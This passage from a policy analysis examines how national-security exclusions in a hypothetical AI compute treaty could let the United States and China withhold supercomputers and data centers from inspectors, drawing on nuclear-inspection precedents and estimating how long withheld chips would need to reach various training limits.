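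Warhead simulation and AI training favor different arithmetic. Simulating a warhead usually requires double precision, in which each number takes up 64 bits, because small rounding errors would build up. AI training can use less precise numbers, of 16 or even 8 bits, which modern chips process far faster. Lux can reach 0.317 exaflops in double precision and 20 exaflops in 8-bit training, according to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, which operates it. That makes it about 63 times faster in 8-bit arithmetic.

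The TOP500 ranks machines by double-precision speed, so it is a poor guide to AI capacity. Lux ranked only 14th in November, although AMD built it for AI. LineShine, a Chinese machine, has led the list since June, but experts told Reuters that this did not make it the fastest for AI, according to The Express Tribune (2026). It came fourth on a test closer to AI work. Negotiators who relied on the TOP500 would overstate the AI capacity of some machines and understate that of others.

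The weapons laboratories might eventually buy chips poorly suited to AI. Sandia's managers worry that Nvidia and AMD now design mainly for AI customers, and by some measures Nvidia's new Rubin chips are slower in double precision than earlier ones. Sandia has been testing an alternative from NextSilicon, an Israeli startup. If weapons scientists moved to chips that could barely train a model, their machines could be left out of a treaty at little risk. For now, though, Los Alamos is buying Rubin chips. Discovery's chips are meant for both simulation and AI, and AMD (2025) advertises them as a way to "train, simulate, and deploy AI models".

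El Capitan could already carry out a very large training run. On its maker's ratings, its AMD chip is about as fast as an Nvidia H100 at 16-bit arithmetic. If each chip sustained the same rate as in the earlier examples, the machine's capacity over 90 days would be:

46,080 chips × 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second × 7.8 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations

A training run on El Capitan would reach the hypothetical treaty's 10²⁶ limit in about nine weeks. It could take longer, because AI developers have put more work into software for Nvidia's chips than for the AMD chips in El Capitan, and because the run would displace all the weapons work.

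Livermore's public rules for users make such a run less convenient. An ordinary job may use at most 4,150 nodes, or 16,600 chips, for 24 hours. A training program could save its progress and restart every day, but at that size it would need almost six months to reach the limit. Users can also ask for more of the machine. The rules are meant for sharing a busy computer, and the laboratory can change them whenever it likes, so a foreign government couldn't treat them as a safeguard.

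### Would leaving them out distort the totals?

El Capitan, Frontier, Aurora and Lux together have about 150,000 AI-capable chips. xAI's private Colossus cluster in Memphis had about 200,000 by March 2025, most of them faster for AI than the chips in Frontier or Aurora. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that companies owned about 40 percent of the computing performance in its worldwide dataset in 2019 and about 80 percent in 2025. Governments and universities owned most of the rest.

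The administration does not plan to reverse that trend with public money alone. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the government was "not going to design the new biggest machines or build" them, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Genesis Mission Spurs New Government Industry Partnership Model*. He wants the laboratories to share the work with companies.

American companies operate millions of AI chips, so leaving out all four government machines would probably change the national total by no more than a few percent. This change might be smaller than the error in counting chips across hundreds of commercial data centers. The omission could be acceptable under a treaty that limited each country's total compute, if the government's share stayed small.

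A limit on individual training runs is different, because a run on a single excluded machine can break it. El Capitan is a small part of the national total, but a training run on it alone could exceed the 10²⁶ limit. Lux would need more than nine months of uninterrupted work to reach the limit, even if each of its newer chips sustained 10¹⁵ operations per second. The treaty's partners would therefore have good reason to press for information about El Capitan, and much less for Lux.

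### Four levels of disclosure, tried on El Capitan

The nuclear Additional Protocol requires more detail about some things than others. According to a Department of Energy fact sheet, a state gives only general information about fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material, but reports the location, status and production of each uranium mine. It must report holdings of uranium and thorium only above certain amounts. An AI treaty could likewise require full details of commercial clusters and less detail about a weapons laboratory's computer.

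A full declaration of El Capitan would cover its hardware, its largest training run of the year and how users had divided its time. Livermore has published most of the physical details, so the declaration would mainly reveal how the machine was used. A sudden rise in weapons simulation might suggest that engineers had found a fault in a warhead or were designing a new one. The size of the largest training run would show how heavily the laboratory relied on AI. These are legitimate secrets, and the United States would almost certainly refuse to share them.

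If the United States declared only the machine's existence and its chip count, it would reveal almost nothing. A foreign government would learn which of Livermore's two figures was correct. It could already work out from public data that El Capitan could do a run above the limit, but it would not know whether anyone had done one. Inspectors could still use the count to check later that the machine had not grown.

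The same level of detail would reveal more about Mission. Its GPU total would roughly show how much of Los Alamos's new capacity suits AI better than traditional simulation. But suppliers and the TOP500 may well publish enough to work out the number once the machine is running, as they did for Lux. In that case, an official count would reveal it only a little earlier.

The United States could instead give a single total for all the machines it withheld, without naming them. This might expose more than declaring each machine, even though it looks more discreet. Suppose the total were 60,000 chips and El Capitan were the only publicly known machine among them. A foreign analyst could subtract its 46,080 chips and conclude that secret machines held the other 13,920. If the total rose by 5,000 the following year with no announcement from any laboratory, the analyst would know that a secret program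 had expanded. An intelligence agency would object to that much more than Livermore would object to confirming El Capitan's chip count, which is already on its website.

A total is also hard to check, since inspectors wouldn't know where to find the chips. States would still have to declare one if the treaty capped the number of chips each could withhold. The United States could reveal less by declaring its publicly known machines separately and rounding the total for the rest, for example to the nearest 10,000 chips.

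Leaving El Capitan out of the American declaration would protect no important secret, because other governments already know where the machine is, what it is for and how fast it runs. They would notice the omission and wonder what else was missing. Leaving a machine out is more useful when its existence is secret, as might be the case for one run by an intelligence agency. Yet if Congress copied its law on nuclear inspections, which bars the declaration of any Energy Department location of direct national security significance, officials would probably have to omit El Capitan as well.

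For the known weapons machines, the best choice seems to be to declare that each one exists and how many chips it has. The other side could then calculate the most each machine could do, and the United States would give up almost no secrecy.

If an AI treaty copied the Additional Protocol's annual update, which is due on 15 May and covers the previous calendar year, the United States would not have to report a machine that started up in January 2027 until May 2028. By then, the machine could have finished several large training runs. The protocol requires faster reports on exports of specialized nuclear equipment, within 60 days of the end of each quarter. A similar quarterly rule for new chips would reduce the longest delay from 16 months to about five.

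### Private chips on federal land

Companies are putting their own money into machines at the national laboratories, which makes it harder to separate government computers from private ones. AMD and the Energy Department are both paying for Lux, which the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility runs on the department's behalf. AMD says Lux and Discovery together represent $1 billion of private and public investment. Public descriptions don't make clear who owns the chips in Lux. Oracle was originally a partner, but according to Lockwood, mentions of the company disappeared around early 2026. Lockwood also understands that AMD buys time on the machine from the laboratory.

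Half of Lux's time goes to the Genesis Mission. AMD uses some of the rest for development and testing, and other companies and public bodies can pay for a share. The smallest purchase would let a customer run 3,200 chips for 18 days, enough for about 5 × 10²⁴ operations at the rate assumed above. All the paid time in a year would allow about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, so no customer could exceed a 10²⁶ limit on Lux within a year, even if the treaty did not cover the machine.

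Lux does not handle classified work, but its security rules allow export-controlled data, and the laboratory plans to admit data covered by the stricter rules on military technology. Weapons designers and river forecasters could then share the machine. If "associated with" is read broadly, one defense customer might be enough to exclude the whole computer. A narrower approach would be to declare the machine and protect that customer's files.

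Argonne wants to build a much larger project, a supercomputing center with 100,000 GPUs on its grounds, as Smith (2026) reported in July in *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center*. Private investors would have to raise at least $6 billion in the first 18 months. Nvidia has agreed to supply GPUs as the main partner, but Argonne was still asking other organizations how they might pay for the center, govern it or reserve capacity there. Its request for information did not award a construction contract or settle who would own the chips. Nvidia announced Solstice as a 100,000-GPU machine in 2025, so the center may be a new plan for some of the same capacity.

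The government has offered federal land to private developers for AI data centers. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose Idaho National Laboratory, the Oak Ridge Reservation, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina as sites. That October the Air Force invited proposals for land on five bases. Under both offers, developers would finance, build and run the data centers while the government kept the land.

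A rule written for government "locations" could cover such a tenant, but it wouldn't have to. A leased plot at Savannah River would probably still count as an Energy Department location, because the department owns the ground. But the nuclear statute also requires the location to have direct national security significance, and training a commercial model there does not give it any. Officials would need another reason to exclude the building, such as a classified customer inside it.

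Officials might exclude a private data center from inspection because of what is nearby. The Oak Ridge Reservation contains the Y-12 plant, which makes uranium parts for warheads, and Savannah River supplies the tritium gas that warheads use. Inspectors on their way to a data center at either site might see roads, security posts or deliveries that the government wanted to hide. On an air base, a rule like the Defense Department's nuclear instruction would give officials even more discretion, because closeness to a defense site can be enough to justify an exclusion.

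A fence and a separate entrance would remove much of this problem, and they would be cheap to add before construction. An AI treaty could also define a location by the building and its operator instead of by who owns the land. The declaration would then list the data center under the tenant's name and leave out the weapons plant beside it. Without such a definition, a developer could improve its chances of avoiding inspection by renting land from a national security agency.

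The Argonne plan shows why that definition could matter. If its 100,000 new Nvidia GPUs each sustained 10¹⁵ operations per second, they could reach the 10²⁶-operation limit in about 12 days, while El Capitan would need nine weeks. An exclusion that covered tenants could therefore withhold more AI compute than one that covered every known weapons machine.

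## How much could China withhold?

China would have at least as much legal room as the United States to keep AI sites away from foreign inspectors. Its laws treat economic and technological strength as part of national security, and its leaders have spent two decades trying to bring civilian and military industry together. Beijing could use both facts to argue for withholding almost any large data center from inspection. The evidence of what Chinese AI companies actually do for the military is thinner, and it supports withholding far fewer of them.

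### What military-civil fusion is

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of joining civilian and military research, industry and infrastructure. According to *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), Hu Jintao introduced the policy in 2007, and it is a pillar of Xi Jinping's defense agenda. An earlier policy worked mostly in the opposite direction. From 1978, Deng Xiaoping encouraged state-owned arms makers to produce civilian goods to help the economy.

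Under Xi, Beijing wants the People's Liberation Army (PLA) to draw on technology from civilian companies and universities. It also wants private bidders to put pressure on the state-owned conglomerates that have long dominated arms production. Since 2017 Xi has chaired a Communist Party commission that directs the policy. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology does much of the practical work. It regulates civilian technology companies and houses the agency that oversees the defense industry. It also supervises the "Seven Sons of National Defense," universities that do research for the PLA.

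Chinese officials now use the term "military-civil fusion" less often in public. McFaul and colleagues find that the goals have stayed the same and call the reasons for the change in language unclear. One plausible reason is that the phrase began to hurt Chinese companies once American officials cited it when restricting them. Party documents now tend to refer to an integrated national strategic system. If Beijing withheld an AI site from inspection, it would therefore probably not mention fusion, and its security and secrecy laws would give it better wording anyway.

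### What Chinese law counts as security

The National Security Law of 2015 defines security as a condition in which important national interests are free from danger. In DigiChina's translation, *National Security Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2015), those interests include sovereignty, territory, and the "sustained development of the economy and society and other major State interests". Article 24 adds strategic high technology, and Article 25 adds core network and information technologies. Article 59 lets the state review construction projects and key technologies for security risks. A large AI data center would fit under several of these headings even if it had no military customer.

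An official who invokes the American nuclear exclusion has to claim some direct link to national security, which the Chinese definition does not require. Zheng Shuna, a senior legislative official, denied that the definition was vague and called it "very clear-cut", according to C3S, an Indian group that studies China. An essay translated in Human Rights in China's *China's National Security Law* (2015) argued that legislation was extremely unlikely to define such an elusive concept exactly. That criticism also applies to the United States, which left "direct national security significance" undefined in its agreement with the IAEA.

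China's State Secrets Law, revised in 2024, governs what people may disclose. Article 2 defines state secrets as matters with "a vital bearing on national security and interests" that officials have identified through legal procedures, according to LexisNexis' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024). Under Article 13, the matters that can qualify include military activity, economic and social development, science and technology, and anything else that the national secrecy agency designates. The agency could plausibly use any of the last three categories to classify the number of chips in a commercial data center.

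NPC Observer (2024), a website that follows Chinese legislation, set the 2010 law, a draft and the final revision side by side. Several of the provisions would matter to an inspector:

- Nobody may open a military zone or another secret site to outsiders without official approval (Article 40). The revision also calls for tighter secrecy in the areas around secret military facilities and other important secret units.
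- Companies that build secret information systems or develop weapons need a secrecy license, much as American contractors need a facility clearance (Article 41).
- Government bodies must protect data that becomes a state secret only when somebody combines it (Article 36).

The rule on surrounding areas resembles the Pentagon's nuclear instruction, which can exclude a facility because it is near a defense site. The rule on combined data could give Chinese officials a reason to treat a national list of data centers as secret. American officials had a similar worry about their draft nuclear declaration.

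The revision also brought "work secrets" into the law. Article 64 defines these as matters that government bodies produce or obtain in their duties and that are not state secrets but would do some harm if leaked. The law leaves the details to separate rules. Geotechnopolit's *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* argues that foreign observers have exaggerated the change. It says the category mainly binds officials, has existed in civil service law since 2005, and resembles the US government's "controlled unclassified information". The comparison is fair, but the category could still be a problem for a treaty. An AI company's own chip inventory would probably not be a work secret, but once the company had filed it with a ministry, the ministry would have obtained it in the course of its duties and might refuse to pass it on.

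Some Chinese rules favor disclosure. Article 4 of the State Secrets Law requires officials to disclose information when other laws oblige them to, so a statute implementing an AI treaty could open the necessary records. Article 37 allows government bodies to give secrets to foreign organizations if they follow the relevant state rules. Article 58 provides for punishing officials who classify too much or too little, if the consequences are serious. The National Administration of State Secrets Protection's classification rules, *国家秘密定密管理规定* (2025), require government bodies to keep classification minimal and precise.

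Official rhetoric is broader. Ren (任, 2026) wrote in *“4·15”全民国家安全教育日*, an article for the national security education day in April 2026, that secrecy work must reach as far as the field of national security does. That field already includes the economy and advanced technology, so little falls outside it.

How much to withhold would ultimately be a political decision. A Communist Party body under the top leadership determines what is secret and who may disclose it (WilmerHale, *China Revised the State Secrets Law*, 2024). An American president who wanted to admit nuclear inspectors to an Energy Department weapons site would face a prohibition passed by Congress. Xi would face no comparable obstacle, so China could open a site faster than the United States. It could also close the site just as fast, and Chinese courts would be unlikely to interfere.

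### What the PLA buys from private companies

McFaul and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) produced the most detailed public evidence of how far civilian AI companies serve the Chinese military. They collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. They found the notices through keyword searches, sorted them with language models and checked a sample by hand. Their definition of "AI-related" was broad and included language models, drones, logistics software and virtual reality.

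At least one contract went to each of 1,560 organizations. The study's closer analysis covered the 338 that had won two or more. Of these, 243 (72 percent) were "nontraditional vendors", its term for companies that reported no state ownership. They won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned companies or the research institutions. About two-thirds of these vendors had started after 2010.

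By value, however, state-owned companies rank first, with $242.9 million in contracts. Nontraditional vendors won $100.8 million, about 26 percent of the recorded value among the repeat winners, and research institutions won $43.4 million. The nontraditional vendors' average contract was worth about $170,000, less than a quarter of the state-owned companies' average. Private firms appear often in the notices, but mostly as suppliers of small projects.

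Such contracts would pay for very little computing. Suppose that a vendor spent the whole average contract on renting chips as fast as an Nvidia H100, at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour:

$170,000 ÷ $2 = 85,000 chip-hours, or about 39 chips for 90 days

At the rate used in earlier examples, those chips could perform about 1.2 × 10²³ operations, less than 1/800 of the hypothetical treaty's limit of 10²⁶. Even if all of the $535.5 million in the notices that gave a price had been spent on renting chips, it would have covered only about 15,000 of them for the two years. Most of it went on other things, including drones and simulators.

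The notices leave out classified purchases, which are the most likely to involve large secret systems, and part of the data for early 2023 is missing. The paper does not claim that the notices represent everything the PLA buys. It also relies on what companies said about their own ownership, and it says many of the nontraditional vendors almost certainly have indirect or hidden ties to the state. The totals are therefore better evidence of how many private firms take part than of how much AI the military has.

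Ownership can make it unclear which companies an exclusion for military suppliers would cover. iFlytek Digital, the most successful private vendor, won 20 contracts, including one for a speech processing and translation system. It was a subsidiary of iFlytek, a well-known speech recognition company, until 2021, when iFlytek reportedly sold its shares to a group whose ultimate owners included its own executives. If Beijing excluded military suppliers from inspection, it would have to say whether the exclusion covered only iFlytek Digital or also iFlytek, since the contract notices would not settle the question.

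A later study of PLA requests supports this. In February 2026, CSET reported that most of the requests it examined had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, and that the military was probably trying to reach commercial suppliers.

### DeepSeek, Alibaba and the Pentagon's list

American officials have made stronger claims about particular companies. In June 2025 a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, was willingly supporting China's military and intelligence operations. The official gave no public proof that the company itself had done so, and DeepSeek did not respond. In December 2025 American lawmakers asked the Pentagon to add DeepSeek to its list of Chinese military companies, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US adds Alibaba and others to list of firms* (2026).

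There is good evidence that the PLA uses DeepSeek's models. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found references to them in procurement records and military research papers, and reported that private firms had won more of the PLA's DeepSeek-related contracts than state-owned ones. But DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so a contractor can download a model and adapt it for the PLA without DeepSeek's help. The data center where DeepSeek trains its models would not become a military site just because a military system was built on one of them.

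In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that a White House memo accused Alibaba, which runs China's largest cloud business and develops the Qwen models, of helping Chinese military operations against American targets. Alibaba called the claims false. After the Pentagon listed it in June 2026, the company said there was "no basis" for the decision and threatened legal action, according to Ynetnews' *Pentagon targets Alibaba, Baidu and BYD over alleged China military ties*. Baidu also rejected its designation, and Tencent said it would challenge its January 2025 listing.

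The Pentagon published the list on 8 June 2026. It added 65 entities (17 parent companies and 48 subsidiaries) and removed 10 companies, according to Holland & Knight (2026). Mint's *Alibaba, Baidu and BYD are now US-designated military companies in a blacklist* put the new total at 188 companies. An earlier version appeared in February, but the Pentagon withdrew it within minutes without explanation, Fortune (2026) reported. That version left out the memory chip makers CXMT and YMTC, which the June list restored.

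A listing mainly stops the Pentagon from buying from the company, directly since June 2026 and through third parties from 2027. It is not a sanction, and it does not prove that the company works for the PLA. According to Mint, the Pentagon justified adding Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD by citing their affiliation with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and argued that their commercial activity supports China's defense industrial base even if they have no direct relationship with the military.

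This argument could be awkward for American negotiators. If affiliation with a ministry makes Alibaba a contributor to Chinese defense, Beijing could use the same reasoning to keep Alibaba's data centers out of an inspection system. The United States would then have to argue that the sites were civilian. China would also have to reverse itself, since its embassy in Washington accused the Pentagon of "overstretching the concept of national security", according to Hindustan Times' *U.S. Expands List of Chinese Tech Companies it Says Assists Beijing’s Military*. However, Beijing could avoid the contradiction because its own definition of national security is so broad. It could withhold an Alibaba site for the sake of economic or technological security and still deny that the company serves the PLA.

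### Could Beijing exclude almost any AI site?

China could probably withhold whatever it chose, as a matter of law, if a treaty let each country decide what its own national security required. Article 11 of its National Security Law makes every enterprise responsible for safeguarding national security. Beijing could also say that any large AI cluster is a reserve for the armed forces, as Washington might say of a commercial campus, and decades of official policy would support the claim.

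Shared infrastructure could support the argument for a narrow exclusion. A cloud company can serve a city government, a bank and a military contractor from the same building. If one customer's secret work exempted the whole building from inspection, the exclusion would expand as the company added customers.

| Ground for withholding | What it could cover | What would restrain Beijing |
|---|---|---|
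| Classified work by a licensed contractor | The halls where the work takes place | The terms of the license and contract |
| Ties to the military under fusion | Every site of a company that supplies the PLA | The companies' own denials that they have such ties |
| Economic or technological security | Almost any large AI data center | Mainly the wish to keep the treaty alive |

One reason to doubt that China would make such a broad claim is that military-civil fusion has worked unevenly. Beijing began pushing harder for private suppliers in 2016, when it listed the sectors where it wanted them, but red tape and corruption still hold these suppliers back, according to South China Morning Post's *Why red tape is a bigger challenge than US*. The CSET figures are consistent with that. A company that has won two small contracts for translation software still has overwhelmingly civilian data centers,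 and many AI companies may sell nothing to the military.

Close ties between AI companies and the armed forces are also no longer unique to China. Most leading American developers now have agreements with the Pentagon. The ceilings on the four awards of July 2025 add up to more than the total for all notices in the CSET dataset that list a price, though the sums first committed do not. If military-civil fusion justified excluding Alibaba, it is hard to see why the Pentagon agreements would not justify excluding Google.

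China would also lose by excluding every site. It would presumably sign an AI treaty to restrain or observe American developers, and the United States would not keep admitting inspectors to its own data centers if China opened none. The prospect of losing that access should best deter a sudden, total exclusion. It would do less to stop China from withholding a few more sites each year, particularly if the treaty didn't limit the number of excluded sites or require a count of them.

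### China's record with inspectors

China's nuclear agreements show that it prefers to promise little at first. Its voluntary agreement with the IAEA, in force since 1989, is much like the American one. China lists civil nuclear plants, and the IAEA chooses which to inspect. The agency has chosen plants including a power reactor at Qinshan and a uranium enrichment plant in Shaanxi that uses Russian technology.

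China signed its Additional Protocol at the end of 1998, and it took effect in March 2002, almost seven years before the American one. The Chinese protocol is much narrower than the American one. It mainly requires China to report its nuclear trade and cooperation with states that have no nuclear weapons, which helps the IAEA check those states. It does not give inspectors the wide access inside China that the model protocol would. Because China had accepted so few obligations, it had less need for a national security exclusion than the United States did.

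If negotiators of an AI treaty looked only at how often each side invoked an exclusion, China might appear more open than the United States while declaring much less. They would also have to compare what each side declared.

Voluntary reporting has also proved easy to stop. In the late 1990s China and eight other countries agreed to report their civil stocks of plutonium to the IAEA every year. China stopped after 2017, as it was expanding its ability to produce plutonium. This broke no treaty, because the arrangement wasn't binding.

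By its own count, China has received several hundred inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention since 1997. Many were routine visits to chemical plants. Others concerned chemical weapons that Japanese forces abandoned in China in 1945, which Beijing wants to publicize and wants Japan to destroy. These inspections show that Chinese officials can organize visits while protecting commercial secrets, but they provide little evidence of how China would treat inspectors at a sensitive military site.

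Since 2021 the US State Department has reported that it cannot certify China's compliance with the convention, citing military institutes' research on toxins and drug-based agents. No challenge inspection of these institutes has taken place, so nobody knows whether China would admit the inspectors.

The closest thing to a test came in 1993, before the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect. American officials said a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, was taking chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. After weeks of dispute, China agreed to let Saudi officials search the ship in a Saudi port with American advisers present. They found none of the chemicals, and the United States declined to apologize. Chinese officials and commentators still cite the episode as proof that American intelligence is an unreliable basis for an inspection.

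China's position in the talks on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty three years later fits that experience. China resisted letting states base inspection requests on their own intelligence and wanted a two-thirds majority to approve any inspection, but settled for 30 votes out of 51. The test-ban treaty, which has never entered into force, would allow an inspection only after a vote in favor, whereas under the Chemical Weapons Convention an inspection goes ahead unless the Executive Council stops it. For AI, Beijing would probably prefer the test-ban rule, which would make it harder to use satellite pictures or an informant's report to get inspectors into an undeclared data center.

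### What Chinese officials and scholars say about AI

Chinese officials have said much more about sovereignty than about verification. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China called on countries and companies to respect other states' sovereignty and laws when they supply AI abroad. It also supported a leading role for the United Nations and opposed exclusive groupings. In July 2025 China proposed a world AI cooperation organization and offered to host it in Shanghai. The published plans focused on technical standards, development and access to AI for poorer countries, and did not propose a body to inspect data centers.

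China can emphasize sovereignty and still accept inspections, because a state exercises its sovereignty when it consents to them. China accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention on that basis. But its emphasis on sovereignty suggests that it would want inspectors to answer to a body in which it has a vote, and would resist a system run by the United States and its allies.

Some Chinese scientists have gone further than their government. At a meeting in Venice in September 2024, Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, joined Western and other Chinese scientists in a statement calling for research into verifying developers' safety claims, and potentially those of states. The statement shows that senior Chinese researchers consider verification a respectable subject. But it does not commit Beijing to anything, and checking a safety claim can be much less intrusive than letting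 a foreign inspector count chips at a site the PLA uses.

Secrecy officials are likely to be harder to persuade. When China issued detailed rules under the State Secrets Law in 2024, they described the contest between stealing and protecting secrets as a "competition and confrontation in scientific and technological capabilities", according to China's State Council. Officials with that outlook would probably see an inspector in an AI data center as a risk even if the site did no military work.

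### Why a broad American exclusion would help China withhold more

A national security exclusion in a treaty would normally give both countries the same right to withhold. If the United States insisted on the wording of its nuclear agreement, China could also exclude activities of "direct national security significance" and anything associated with them. If the treaty left those words undefined and gave each state sole discretion, China would interpret them in light of its own laws. The United States would find it hard to demand an explanation, because it told the IAEA in 2002 that it did not have to explain its own exclusions to anyone.

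Suppose Washington excluded the 100,000-chip campus in the earlier example because 2,000 of its chips did classified work. China could then exclude a 100,000-chip Alibaba campus where a PLA contractor rented 2,000 chips. Neither government could inspect the other's campus. If Washington had excluded only the hall with the classified chips, it could have pressed China to do the same and open the other 98,000 chips to inspection.

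The United States might lose more information than China would from a rule that lets both countries withhold whole sites. Journalists have obtained Pentagon AI contracts by suing for them, American companies publish a lot about their data centers for investors, and Congress can hold hearings. China's rivals would have fewer such sources on China. The PLA has published valuable award notices, but it can stop.

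The commercial campuses of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu are too large to conceal, so China could keep inspectors out only by openly refusing them entry. Under a narrow exclusion, that refusal would be a visible breach to which the United States could respond, whereas an exclusion copied from the American nuclear agreement would make it lawful. American officials might object that China would hide its military computing whatever the treaty said, so a narrow exclusion would bind only the more law-abiding side. That could be true of secret military installations, but it is less convincing for the commercial campuses.

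## How much does an exclusion weaken verification?

An exclusion hardly affects what inspectors can learn about the sites a state declares, but it can stop them from ruling out a breach anywhere else. The seriousness of this gap depends on how much compute is withheld relative to the treaty's limit. The 2,000-chip hall in the earlier example would need about 20 years to train a model on the scale of xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025. Researchers proposed a much stricter limit the same year, which the hall could break in two weeks.

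### Correct and complete declarations

Nuclear inspectors distinguish between a correct declaration, in which everything is true, and a complete one, which includes everything the agreement covers. They can check correctness by visiting the listed sites and comparing what they find with the list. To check completeness, they have to look for unlisted sites, and they can never visit enough places to be certain that none remain.

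Suppose a state declares 500,000 AI chips at 40 sites, and inspectors visit all 40 and confirm the count. An exclusion wouldn't affect those inspections, but a satellite picture of a forty-first data center would no longer be good evidence of a breach, because the state could lawfully have left it undeclared.

The IAEA could accept incomplete declarations from the United States because it had no limit to enforce there. But inspectors enforcing a cap on the size of training runs would need to establish that no run anywhere in the country had exceeded it.

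Iraq's missiles show how much harder completeness is to check. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles, and gave a Special Commission, UNSCOM, the job of finding and destroying them. By October 1997 UNSCOM could account for 817 of the 819 long-range missiles Iraq had imported, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the activities of the Special Commission* (1997). UNSCOM knew the starting total and could work through what had happened to the missiles, such as the 516 Iraq had fired during its war with Iran and the 93 it had fired during the Gulf War. But UNSCOM had no reliable starting total for the missiles Iraq had tried to build itself, and it could not establish what had become of many critical parts.

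AI inspectors would face the same difference. If a country imports its AI chips, inspectors could compare its declaration with the total from the sellers' records. If it makes its own, as China increasingly does, they would also need access to the chip factories, and an exclusion might cover some of those too.

### What inspectors lose

Most obviously, an exclusion lets a state do prohibited work in a place inspectors may not enter. A training run can start and finish inside one building, whereas a missile program eventually needs test flights that outsiders can track.

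Inspectors can also lose track of chips that enter an excluded hall. At a declared site, inspectors can follow each chip by its serial number from delivery to scrapping. But a state could move 5,000 chips into an excluded hall, send them on to a secret site, and report a few years later that they had worn out.

Iraq made such claims about its missile engines, saying that it had destroyed most of the parts in 1991 without telling UNSCOM, including nine truckloads at a place called Al Alam. When UNSCOM dug there in September 1997, everything it recovered fitted on one 12-ton vehicle and accounted for only 10 to 15 percent of the major engine parts. The United Nations reported that Iraq then said for the first time that it had secretly dug up most of the remains in 1992 and melted them down. This may have been true, but Iraq provided no documents to support it.

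A small number of missing chips can matter even in a country with millions. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the danger depends on how many chips go unmonitored, not just on their share of the total. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans.

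A state could also train a model secretly in an excluded hall, then copy the file of weights to a commercial data center. Inspectors there would see chips serving a finished model, which a treaty on training would allow. They might notice that no approved training run matched the model, but the state could answer that it came from lawful military work.

New training methods are even easier to move than weights, since a researcher can remember them. Under the MIRI proposal, medium-sized training runs could use only methods on an approved list, and an unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research. An exclusion would weaken that evidence, because the method could have come from permitted classified work.

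Finally, a state that obeys the treaty can't prove it, so the other side still has to plan for what an excluded hall could be used for. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes how such doubts can grow. A government that fears spying restricts access, which leaves its rival uncertain. Politicians in the rival country use that uncertainty to demand more intrusive checks, which increase the fear of spying.

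### How long a hidden training run would take

The time that withheld chips need to reach a training limit follows from a division:

time to reach the limit = limit ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilization)

Utilization is the share of a chip's rated speed that a training program achieves. It is well below 100 percent because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Suppose each chip is rated at 10¹⁵ operations per second, about the speed of an Nvidia H100, and utilization is 40 percent. Each chip then performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, the figure used in earlier examples.

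The result depends heavily on the limit. Scher and colleagues propose banning training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requiring approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. They chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. Several existing models are already above it, including DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10²⁴. For 1,000 withheld chips, the calculation is:

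10²⁴ ÷ (1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 29 days

A treaty meant only to stop models larger than those of 2025 would have a far higher limit. The research group Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, 500 times the MIRI limit. A training run of that size would take about four years on 10,000 chips, or about 145 days on 100,000.

| Withheld chips | Time to 10²⁴ (MIRI proposal) | Time to 10²⁶ (earlier examples) | Time to 5 × 10²⁶ (Grok 4) |
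|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years | 40 years |
| 2,000 (the hall on the invented campus) | 14 days | 4 years | 20 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 10 months | 4 years |
| 46,080 (El Capitan) | 15 hours | 9 weeks | 10 months |
| 100,000 (the whole invented campus) | 7 hours | 29 days | 145 days |

An exclusion that is tolerable under a treaty with a high compute limit can therefore ruin verification under one with a low limit. With a limit near Grok 4's training compute, a government could leave a few thousand chips uninspected for years without much risk of a prohibited run. With the MIRI limit, a government could complete a prohibited run within a month on almost any useful military cluster, so the MIRI proposal would require every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations.

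The formula leaves out improvements in training methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continues, the 10,000 chips that need four years to match Grok 4 with today's methods would need only about five months with the methods available two years from now. A state could wait two years to start and still finish well before one that started immediately. A single invention can also reduce the computing needed abruptly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced it by a factor of about seven, according to an estimate they cite.

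The formula also does not cover work on a model that already exists, such as fine-tuning. The MIRI proposal sets a separate, lower limit of 10²³ operations for further training of finished models. The 2,000-chip hall could reach that limit in about 35 hours. The hall could also give a finished model more time to reason about each problem, which can improve its answers without further training. A limit on training would not apply to this use, called inference, no matter how many chips the state withheld for it.

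Some of the omissions make hidden training look easier than it would be. Developers usually run many smaller experiments before a large training run, and some large runs fail. A secret program would need experienced staff and suitable data. It might not reach 40 percent utilization, especially if it spread the work across several sites with slow connections between them. Newer chips would shorten the times in the table, but these difficulties could lengthen them considerably.

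### What intelligence can see from outside

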